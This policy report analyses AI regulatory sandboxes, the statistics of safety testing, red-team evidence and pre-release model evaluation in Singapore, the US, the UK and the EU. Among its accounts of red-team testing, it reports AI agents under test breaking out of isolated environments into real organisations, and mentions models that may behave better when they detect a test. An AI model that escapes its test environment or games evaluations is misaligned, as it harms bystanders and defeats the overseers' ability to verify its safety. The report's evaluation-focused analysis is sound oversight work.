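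How models compare also depends partly on how failure is defined, including whether nonsense counts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma failed to refuse in about 14% of its answers but almost never wrote nonsense, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote nonsense in about 6%.

Setting a threshold takes almost no effort, but the authority has to do it before anyone sees the results. Utah did this for Legion Health but not for Doctronic. Without an agreed threshold, a firm that scores 91% can always argue afterward that 90% was enough. The sandbox plan is the natural place for the threshold, so an authority needs no new law to set one.

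An always-open, theme-neutral sandbox needs a law to act on some of the results. If testers discover that a product can help someone break into networks, the sandbox authority can end the test, but the firm can release the product the next day unless a licensing requirement or a statute prevents it. The FCA has that power over an unlicensed lender but much less over a company that sells software to lenders.

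### What harmless trials can prove

Live testing often produces a simple result, which is that many people used the product and none came to harm. Suppose the product causes harm in a share *p* of conversations, and that the conversations are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* conversations is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time:

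*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 3 in this rule of thumb comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same rule gave the upper bound on SmartGuideline's hallucination rate. Drug companies apply it to side effects that no patient in their trials had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

| Harmless trials | Highest rate still plausible | Harms that rate would cause in a million uses |
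|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

If the debt chatbot gets through 500 conversations without misleading anyone, that is good evidence that it misleads fewer than one customer in 50. The true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would be a scandal at a large bank. If it misleads one customer in the 500 conversations, that upper limit rises to about 0.95%.

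Only conversations that someone checks count. If the bank's advisers read 200 a week, they will have read 5,200 after six months, and a clean record would then rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,700. Reaching 30,000 would take almost three years. The bank could use a second model to check the rest, but the AI judge in the Philips test scored some inappropriate summaries too highly, so a clean record from an unchecked judge is weaker evidence.

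Repeated questions and model updates also make the real number of trials smaller than it looks. If fifty customers each ask much the same question ten times, their 500 questions amount to fewer than 500 independent trials. And if the supplier updates the model after 15,000 harmless conversations, strictly speaking the count for the new version restarts at zero.

Authorities often have to make a finer distinction, such as between an acceptable product and one twice as harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests. Suppose a harm rate of 0.05% is acceptable and 0.1% is not. By Kaur's formula, the acceptable model would get through all 520 prompts without harm 77% of the time and the unacceptable one 59% of the time, so a clean record barely helps to tell them apart. If the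 two rates are 0.5% and 1%, the chances fall to about 7% and 0.5%, which makes a clean record strong evidence for the better model. Kaur concludes that today's test sets are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Testers can learn more from a small sample by estimating how likely each question is to draw out a harmful answer, even when the model would nearly always refuse. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took the ten riskiest questions in a sample, measured how steeply the risk rose towards the top, and extended that line to a much larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

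A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an estimate that rough is still more useful than a count of zero. The method assumes that the questions people ask after release resemble those in the sample. It also works best with access to the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, which a firm renting a model may not have.

### Why ordinary use is a poor guide to misuse

The 3/n rule applies only to people who behave like those in the test. Suppose an odd form of words makes the debt chatbot reveal another customer's balance. No ordinary customer would think of it, so the bank could watch 30,000 harmless conversations without learning of the problem. A thief will look for such wording on purpose, perhaps with a program that tries thousands of variations and keeps the most promising. Even if he just repeats an attack that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working each time, he has a 63%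 chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Ordinary use by doctors likewise told the AI Airlock little about TORTUS's safeguard against tricks.

Testing each harmful request once is not enough. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models failed about 5.5% of the time even at their least random setting. The measured failure rate was close to zero after very few tries per prompt and stabilized only after a moderate number.

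Medical researchers have long known that a study can report no harms because the search was inadequate. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For an AI system, a thorough search includes testing by people who are good at breaking such systems.

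Their failures can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Kaur gives the example of a team that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If that team fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous drop by a factor of nine. In the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to lower the odds as much. But if the team would succeed 90% of the time against both models, its failure is no evidence either way. A team can learn these percentages only by practising on models whose faults are already known, and they may still be wrong for a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

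Live testing should therefore follow attack testing, not replace it. Six months without incident among real customers is decent evidence about mistakes but almost none about deliberate misuse, however many customers took part.

### Singapore pairs firms with testers

Singapore has gone furthest in opening product evaluations to firms from any industry. In October 2023, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) set up a sandbox with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit IMDA owns. More than ten international companies were to use it to develop common tests for generative AI (IMDA, *First of its kind Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox for Trusted AI*, 2023).

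They followed it in February 2025 with the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed a generative AI product with 16 specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each product had to be live or intended to go live, an outside organisation had to test it, and the tests had to cover the whole application, not just the underlying model.

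| Organisation | Tester | Product | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport Group | PRISM Eval, Guardrails AI | Chatbot for travellers | Harmful or invented answers |
| Changi General Hospital | Softserve | Summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or follow-up advice |
| Standard Chartered | PwC | Draft emails to wealthy clients | Breaking rules on investment advice |
| MIND Interview | Fairly | Screening of job candidates | Bias by sex and race |
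| Checkmate | Advai | Scam checker for the public | Attackers passing off fraud as genuine |
| Tookitaki | Resaro | Assistant for money-laundering checks | Wrong names, dates and amounts |
| Fourtitude | AIDX | Customer service chatbot in Malaysia | Offending religious or racial sensitivities |

Nobody outside these pairs knows how the products scored. IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the results, and published only the testers' methods and what the testers learned about testing.

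PRISM Eval tested a copy of the airport's chatbot with about 27,000 hostile prompts on six kinds of harmful content. An AI judge scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic and checked them for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. Even if none of the 100 conversations on a topic had a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%.

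PRISM Eval could report how many steps it took on average to draw out a bad answer, but not whether that number was good enough, because the industry has no accepted threshold for public chatbots, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025). PRISM Eval also upgraded its software during the pilot, so the partners had to rewrite their test scripts halfway through. PRISM Eval and the airport each spent about 50 hours on the test, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting the two systems.

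At the hospital, Softserve compared the facts the model extracted from each report with a doctor's version, then ran the extracted facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which follow-up they implied. Checking these steps separately shows where an error began. An overall quality score could hide a fatal error, since a colonoscopy summary may be excellent except for the number of polyps.

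Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, and 13 of the 17 projects had trouble finding suitable test data. Three hundred cases without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1%. Even specialists can misjudge how many cases a test needs. In an essay in the foundation's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. It would actually take about 92,000, and a test with 10,000 would miss the failure 37% of the time.

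The Global AI Assurance Sandbox replaced the pilot on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation says that firms from any industry can join when they are ready, and that each pair has three months to finish its tests and write a case study. The foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* reports that the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. The latest 13 included a hiring agent, a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance, and one that gives children emotional support. The 30 probably include the pilot's 17, in which case the sandbox itself handled only about 13 products in its first ten months.

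The scheme in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) is always open and nearly theme-neutral, although each project must add something new to what the organisers know about testing. But it lacks most of what makes a sandbox regulatory. Under its rules, participants can exclude regulators, the results stay confidential, and nobody certifies the product. The organisers don't supply a computing environment either. They offer something closer to a matchmaking service, which is useful because many firms don't know whom to ask.

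The main weakness is that firms choose their own testers, after commercial discussions. The foundation warns that a tester may use the sandbox to win business, and a tester who hopes for a contract has a reason to be lenient. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit competent testing firms, which should help to exclude unskilled ones but won't remove the incentive to be lenient while the client pays the tester.

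Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* reports that the government ran a separate themed trial of AI agents with Google, and that the trial found potential for automating citizen services as well as risks in oversight, cybersecurity and privacy.

### NIST hides the exam questions

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation began in July 2026. Unlike Singapore's scheme, it tests models instead of products, uses the same tests for every entrant, and publishes the results.

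Organisations can take part as data providers or model providers, according to NIST (2026). A data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a task, and learns how leading models perform on the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same tasks. NIST runs the models in an isolated test environment and keeps the data hidden so that no model can score well from memory.

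Intake is open in principle, with NIST taking models first come, first served as capacity allows, but it accepts only a very limited number in the first of four phases. NIST launched with three tests and results from one model, and hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks.

So far the tasks have little to do with AI safety. The three described in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST does not endorse any entrant, and it warns in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, so a bank could not use a high score in genomics to defend its debt chatbot.

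Even so, NIST provides a neutral tester and results that outsiders can compare, both of which Singapore lacks. A safety version could use hidden sets of harmful requests or attempts to extract customers' data. It would have to replace its questions regularly, because a firm that can submit as often as it likes and see its score each time can gradually adjust its model to fit the hidden questions without ever reading them.

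### The case for open intake

The best argument for open intake is that nobody can schedule evaluations around unpredictable release dates. A developer may finish in March, or find a fault and finish in June. If the next window is five months away, a firm in a voluntary scheme will often launch without the test. Open intake also makes it easier to test updates, since a product may change several times a year and a cohort that opens once a year can test only one of those versions.

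New risks also don't always fit a regulator's chosen theme. A sandbox round on chatbots would exclude a program that makes payments for customers, even if that program were more dangerous. An open scheme would at least let its developer apply.

An always-open sandbox also lets firms join early, while faults are still easy to fix. At Changi Airport, testers changed their priorities partway through after simulated conversations revealed recurring patterns. Such changes are easier when the authority isn't running 20 projects on one timetable.

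### The case against it

Sandbox places are scarce. The FCA has recently accepted about 15 firms a year, and a serious evaluation takes more expert time than an ordinary test of a payment app. If an open scheme also handles applications in the order they arrive, an application for an email assistant can delay a later one for a medical product. Sorting applications by risk would prevent this but wouldn't add places.

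The most damaging objection is that entry is voluntary. As with the FCA's AI Live Testing, a developer that suspects its product would fail can stay away. An authority can make entry more attractive, for example by paying for tests, but only a law can compel an unwilling firm to enter. A voluntary scheme can still improve the products that enter it and develop methods that a later law might require.

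Results from firms that arrive one at a time are also hard to compare, which is one reason the FCA plans more cohorts. This is a serious problem for schemes that write a new plan for each firm, but much less so if every product also goes through some identical tests.

A supervisor that also helps firms risks being captured by them. Buscemi and colleagues note that the OECD recommends including consumers and civil society in sandboxes, partly to avoid capture. Including these groups may broaden the list of risks, but it won't give case officers a reason to fail a firm they have been helping. Separating supervision from assistance would do more to prevent capture.

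### A workable design

An authority could take applications all year and ask each firm what its product does, when it hopes to release it, and what would happen to people if the product failed. It would then order the queue by risk and release date, not by when firms applied. It would also keep some testing time free each quarter for urgent cases.

Products built on language models would all face the same core tests. Singapore's guidance for developers is a sensible starting point. It lists four risks that affect nearly all such products: invented facts, undesirable content, leaked data, and hostile prompts. The authority would keep some of the test questions hidden, as NIST does, ask each one many times, and publish its definition of a failure. A program that reads X-rays or scores loans would need different core tests, so a theme-neutral scheme would probably have to maintain two or three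 sets.

Before relying on the core, the authority should test it on products with deliberate faults. If a chatbot passes as easily with its filter off as with it on, a pass is not evidence that a product is safe.

Further tests would depend on the harm a product could do:

| Example | Before any live test | During the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that drafts internal emails | Core tests | Firm's own monitoring |
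| Debt chatbot | Core tests, bias tests, attackers posing as customers | Limited customers, advisers check a random sample |
| Agent that moves customers' money | All of these, plus skilled attackers with access to the system's internal steps | Low payment limits, a person approves unusual payments |
| Product whose model may have dangerous abilities | Capability evaluation by a specialist government body | None until that body reports |

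The last row keeps the sandbox within its competence. A financial regulator has no reason to build a team to study whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

This layering also lets the same staff test more products. Suppose an authority has five testers who can each spend 1,500 hours a year on evaluations. If every product gets 600 hours, they can finish 12 a year. If the core takes 75 hours, which is within the range of most of Singapore's pilot tests, they can run it on 60 products and still give five of them another 600 hours each. The drawback is that a dangerous product may look harmless in the core, so the authority should occasionally give a low-risk product the full evaluation to see what the core misses.

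Separate teams should run the tests and advise the firm, and the authority, not the firm, should choose and pay any outside tester. Each sandbox plan would state the pass mark and what happens after a failure, such as repairs and a retest, a smaller live test, or no live test. It would also list the changes that send a product back to the core, including a new model, a new data source, a weaker filter or a new purpose. Because the intake is always open, the firm could return the same month.

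The remaining choice is what to publish. If results stay secret, a firm that fails can withdraw and launch anyway without its customers finding out. An authority could require firms to agree on entry that it will publish the core result even if they leave. Some firms would then refuse to apply, and they would tend to be those with the most to hide. One compromise is to let a firm fix its product and repeat the core evaluation once before the authority publishes anything, which gives honest firms a chance to correct mistakes without letting them hide a second failure.

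## What changes when the product is a general-purpose model?

Sandboxes are designed around five assumptions about the product: it has a defined use, the authority can count its users, harm grows with the number of users, the product stays the same during the test, and the firm can undo the test if it goes badly. A bank's debt chatbot fits these assumptions fairly well, even if a general-purpose model writes its answers. The model on its own fits almost none of them, and EU law doesn't allow it into a sandbox.

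### No single use to write into a plan

A sandbox plan starts from what the product is for, because the use determines who could get hurt and what to test. A bank could list its debt chatbot's likely mistakes in an afternoon, but the developer of the underlying model would have to list the mistakes of every product that anyone might build on it.

The developer could test one use, but it would learn little about the others. It could also run a capability evaluation, which tests for the worst things the model might help someone do, whatever people normally use it for. Firms would not list these harms as the product's purpose in an application. EU law takes the second approach to the most advanced models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), their providers must address the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks,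 nuclear, biological or chemical disasters, manipulation of people, violations of their basic rights, and AI that its operators can no longer control.

Other companies also change what a model does after its developer has tested it. They can retrain it on their own data, connect it to new tools, or use it for something the developer never considered, such as ranking job applicants. Under the EU AI Act, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out what the original provider must then give the new one, including technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough,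 so a cautious developer has good reason to include it.

A second duty is harder to avoid. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the system's provider specifying the information, technical access and other help it will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The agreement should help firms that rent a model they can't inspect, but the duty is part of the high-risk rules, so it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

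### One user can be enough

Financial regulators cap the number of customers because ten times as many customers can lose about ten times as much. The harm from a general-purpose model's bad advice also grows roughly with the number of users, but the harm from a model helping someone attack a hospital's computers does not, because one capable user could do all the damage.

A cap does make it less likely that such a person is in the test. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use the model for a serious attack, and the test's users are a random sample of the public. The chance that the group includes at least one attacker then follows from the same arithmetic as for harmless trials:

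| Users | Chance of at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1 million | more than 99.9% |

A test capped at 500 people is fairly safe but uninformative about attacks, because it probably includes no attackers. However, the sample may not be random, since an attacker has more reason than most people to sign up.

A developer can also choose its first users, as well as limit their number. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws by itself. Partners in its Project Glasswing used the model to find and fix flaws before the public release, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI infers from this that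 AI is now finding flaws on a large scale. If that is right, a few skilled users can do a lot with such a model, and hostile ones might too. A trial with trusted partners would reveal this ability, but not how well the safeguards hold against someone who wants to misuse the model.

### Seven weeks at the top

An FCA sandbox test lasts around six months, an Indian one at most five, and one under Singapore's Sandbox Express up to nine. Epoch AI ranks language models on an index that combines many tests of ability, and the top-ranked model has changed 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which also reports the number of changes.

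An ordinary FCA test lasts six months, nearly four times the median time a model stays in the lead. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that the longest lead since GPT-4's was a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1. Before the test starts, a British firm also needs 14 to 19 weeks to reach its first test customer, which is at least twice the median lead.

These figures are only a rough guide to stability, because a model doesn't change when a rival overtakes it. A bank can keep using the old model as long as the supplier offers it. Release dates are more relevant. Suppose a bank had started a six-month test of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the day Anthropic released it. According to Epoch's data, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and Opus 4.7 in April. The test would have ended on 24 May 2026, and Opus 4.8 came out four days later, so the bank's report would have covered a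 model three versions behind the latest.

The bank could have kept the same version throughout, which would have made the result easier to interpret. That is reasonable for a product with a narrow job, such as a debt chatbot, which doesn't need the most capable model, but it is a poor choice for testing a model's dangerous abilities, because governments and other companies most need to know about the newest model. A six-month evaluation would either delay the release by six months or report on a danger that the public had already been exposed to for most of that time, so an evaluation that informs a release has to fit into the weeks before it.

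### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, retrain it, and remove its safeguards. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch's data list DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both from China, among the models people can use this way without restriction.

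The last assumption, that the firm can undo the test, depends on whether it can withdraw the product. India's RBI can end a test and have the firm take its customers off the service. A developer that keeps its weights private can do much the same by cutting off access. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that US lawmakers want developers to build in a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model that poses severe risks. A kill switch would work on the developer's own computers but not on copies that other people have downloaded. The EU can cut a company off from its market, but that wouldn't delete the copies either.

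Publishing weights is therefore a full release, even if the developer calls it a trial. The developer can't limit it to 500 customers or end it after six months, so the important tests have to be finished first. Those tests should include retraining the model to see whether its safeguards survive, because some people who download it will try to remove them. Publishing the weights does let independent researchers examine the model without asking permission. They may find faults that the developer missed, but those faults will already be in every downloaded copy.

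Since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's index measures general ability, so a particular dangerous ability could spread faster or slower. If that average held, an ability that testers found at the start of a six-month test of a closed model would be available in a downloadable model before the test ended.

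### When the test harms outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The agent was being tested on its hacking ability. Soares describes the break-in as the first reported case of an autonomous AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

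These tests had no customers, so an authority that calculated the exposure as it could for OfflinePay, by multiplying the number of customers by the amount each could lose, would have arrived at zero. The organisations that the models entered had not agreed to take part, so a warning to participants or a consent form would not have protected them. Their protection depended on the isolation of the test environment, which evidently failed.

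It is hard to isolate a model well and still test it realistically. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to give it tools and something that resembles a network. A more realistic copy tends to be more complicated, which leaves more room for mistakes. A very simple copy is safer, but if the model failed there, testers would learn less about what it could do elsewhere.

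An authority that allows such a test should have someone other than the test's designers check the isolation beforehand. Someone should also watch the test while it runs and have the power to stop it. The plan should name the people who must immediately warn any affected organisation. The fortnightly reports that suit an Indian payment app would be far too slow, and even the 24 hours that Utah allows its newest participants would be too long during an intrusion. Sandbox authorities have a strong reason to leave these tests to specialists, because OpenAI and Anthropic know their own models better than a financial regulator ever will, and their tests still reached real organisations.

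### Who pays the bystander?

A firm in an EU sandbox remains liable for damage to third parties, as CMS also notes. In a financial test, the bank knows who its customers are and can repay them. But an organisation that finds an intruder in its systems may not know that an AI test was the cause, let alone who ran it. Several parties may also share the blame, such as the model's developer, an outside testing company, and whoever ran the computers. If an authority hosts the test itself, the victim could reasonably ask it to pay as well.

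The plan could simplify this by naming one company, with enough money or insurance, to compensate the victim first and recover the others' shares later. The RBI bases the amount of insurance partly on the largest exposure to a single customer, but nobody can work out an equivalent figure for an intrusion that might hit a hospital or a corner shop. A large developer could pay most claims from its own funds, but a start-up that rents the same model probably couldn't, so the authority should be slower to let the start-up run a test that could reach outsiders.

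A developer's duties under the AI Act are also uncertain when a test that was supposed to be isolated reaches a real company by accident. The act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains that this exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. It isn't clear whether an accidental case counts as real-world testing. Laws on hacking and compensation could still apply.

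### How the EU separates models from systems

The AI Act defines a sandbox as a place to develop and test "an innovative AI system". In a June 2025 paper, FARI, a Brussels AI institute, examined which systems this covers, since a firm with few duties under the act needs little help complying with them. The act does not limit sandboxes to high-risk systems, so a debt chatbot could qualify even if it isn't high-risk. A general-purpose model could not qualify on its own because it isn't a system.

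General-purpose models fall under Articles 51 to 56 instead. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models count as posing systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Article 53 requires all providers to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative. Article 55 adds duties to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice that help companies comply.

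Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties, and it has been able to do so since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. On 29 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, some about safety and outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers can't opt out of these investigations as they can opt out of a sandbox.

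Who supervises an AI system depends largely on who made the underlying model. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, the AI Office supervises the system. The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise nearly everything else. They also supervise several types of system even when one company made both the model and the system, including AI in products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, and some systems that banks, police forces and courts use.

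| Product | Who supervises its provider | Which sandbox could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt chatbot that a bank builds on a rented model | National authority | National |
| General assistant from the company that made the model | AI Office | Union-level, if one opens |
| AI feature of a very large search engine | AI Office | Union-level, if one opens |
| Medical device whose maker also made the model | National authority | National |
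| General-purpose model alone | AI Office | None |

### A sandbox run by the AI Office

The Union-level sandbox in the table is optional. Article 57 allows the AI Office to set one up for the systems it supervises (listed in Article 75(1)), but the Office must run it in close cooperation with the national authorities concerned. The Commission had proposed a 2028 start, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the final law gives no date.

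If a national authority finds that a chatbot's mistakes come from another company's model, it can't order that company to fix them. The AI Office supervises both a model and the systems that the same company builds on it, so in its own sandbox it could trace a fault from one to the other. It could also compare what the company reports about its model with how the finished assistant behaves.

The drawback is that the AI Office would have too many roles. It would advise the company, write the exit report, investigate breaches and impose fines. It would also be responsible for the conformity assessment of high-risk systems that need an outside one, though notified bodies would do the work on the Commission's behalf. A notified body can disagree with a lenient exit report from another country's authority, but may find that harder when the report comes from the institution it is working for. Separate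 teams within the AI Office would help, as they would in any sandbox that both advises and tests.

Staffing is another constraint because a sandbox would need some of the same experts who monitor AI companies. AP reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people for this monitoring in the summer of 2026. The monitoring covers companies from start-ups to the largest American and Chinese developers.

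### Does protection from fines reach the model?

Suppose a developer tests its assistant in the AI Office's sandbox and follows the plan and guidance in good faith. During the test, the AI Office discovers that the developer has not properly assessed the risks of the underlying model. The act protects the developer from fines over the assistant, but it is unclear whether it also protects the developer from fines for breaching its duties as the model's provider.

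The wording of Article 57 favours the developer. According to ai-act-law.eu, the authorities may not impose administrative fines "for infringements of this Regulation", which includes Articles 51 to 56 on general-purpose models. For a Union-level sandbox, references to national authorities also mean the AI Office "where relevant".

The structure of the act suggests that sandbox protection does not extend to a developer's duties for its model. The sandbox plan and the guidance the developer follows both concern a system. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which covers fines on model providers, makes no exception for sandboxes. It requires the Commission to consider a company's formal commitments and any code of practice when setting a fine, but does not list participation in a sandbox. Protection under other laws depends on whether the responsible authority supervised the test, so it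 would be odd if a developer escaped its duties for a model that nobody in the sandbox had examined.

No authority appears to have settled the question. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the broader one would let a company protect a powerful model by entering a minor product built on it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A developer would be wise to get a written answer before joining a sandbox.

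A bank that rents its model is usually not the model's provider, so it has none of a provider's duties to be protected from. The supplier is not in the sandbox and wouldn't be protected by the bank's good conduct.

### Small firms go first

EU sandboxes give priority to small and medium-sized firms. The Union-level sandbox would extend this priority to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. However, most companies behind the systems it would cover are large, because training an advanced general-purpose model is expensive and a platform counts as very large only if at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month. A small developer with its own model could still qualify, as could a small firm whose AI is part of a large platform.

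Large developers can apply too, and could easily pay the actual cost of the service. But if small firms fill the places, a large developer might wait a long time or never get in. Giving small firms priority makes sense if the purpose is to help companies understand the law, since a large developer can afford its own lawyers, but much less sense if the purpose is to find dangerous products before release. It is also nearly the opposite of what Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that called for firm use of the Commission's new powers, recommended. She told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers developing the most capable models.

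The AI Office could pursue both aims without dividing sandbox places between them. It can already demand documents from large developers and evaluate their models without admitting them to a sandbox. It could therefore keep the sandbox for smaller firms with legal questions and use its investigative powers for the most capable models.

### One model, two tests

Suppose a bank in an EU country builds its debt chatbot on a rented model and tests the chatbot in a national sandbox. At about the same time, a government evaluation body tests the model itself. The results below are invented.

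| | Tested as the bank's assistant | Tested as a model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does it mislead people in debt? | Could it help someone break into a network? |
| Set-up | The bank's instructions and filter in place | Filters off, hacking tools, many attempts |
| Who takes part | 500 customers, with advisers checking a sample | Expert testers and no customers |
| Main safeguard | Few customers, and compensation for losses | Isolation |
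| Result | 2 misleading answers in 5,200 checked conversations | 3 successful break-ins in 20 attempts on a mock network |
| Who can order changes | National authority, for the chatbot | AI Office, for the model |

The chatbot did fairly well. Its true rate of misleading answers could be as high as about 0.12%, or one conversation in 830, which the bank and the authority can compare with the limit in their plan. The model's result is much more worrying because an attacker can keep trying. Three successes in 20 is a rate of 15%, which would give someone who made ten attempts about an 80% chance of getting in at least once.

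Both results can be right. The chatbot has no hacking tools, and its filter blocks questions unrelated to debt, so the bank's customers could not easily have used the dangerous ability or even noticed it. The bank could reasonably continue its test after checking that nobody can get around the filter. But another company could rent the same model and connect it to the tools that the chatbot lacks. The authority would not have learned of that risk from the bank's six months of conversations. The evaluators did not learn whether the model gives good advice on debt.

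If the supplier replaces the model after seven weeks, both tests need to be at least partly repeated. Ten banks that rent the model would each have to retest their own chatbot, because their instructions, filters and customers differ, but they could share one evaluation of the model. If a full evaluation takes 600 hours of expert time, sharing it saves 5,400 hours compared with ten separate ones. A bank that retrains the model or gives it new tools would need further tests, because these changes may add abilities that the evaluators did not test.

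If the model's developer instead built the same chatbot and sold it to the bank, customers would see the same answers, but the AI Office would supervise the developer while the national authority still supervised the bank. The developer could no longer test the chatbot in the national sandbox and would have to wait for the AI Office to open its own.

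## How are general-purpose models tested before release now?

No EU sandbox takes a general-purpose model on its own, but governments have other ways to test one. The US and Britain each have a specialist body that tests advanced models if the developer agrees, while the European Commission can test them without that agreement. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers disclose how they manage risks. None of these governments requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Even so, in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model three days after launch, although government experts had tested it beforehand.

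### Testing by agreement

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

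The agreements let CAISI examine a model before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because capability evaluations require it. Experts from other agencies can take part, and CAISI can run tests in classified environments.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. If all of these came after the first agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month. By comparison, the FCA has recently accepted about 15 firms a year into its sandbox. But the agreements provide only for information sharing and voluntary product improvements, and give CAISI no power to stop a release.

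Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models with the developer's consent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), UK AISI, the US government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June 2026. None found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

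President Trump expanded the American arrangement with an executive order on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, agencies must build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The White House had finalised this voluntary framework by 4 August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

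Trusted partners often get a model before the public does, so it is sensible that the government can look for problems before either group has it. But the scope is narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The tests are secret, which stops developers from training for them but also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

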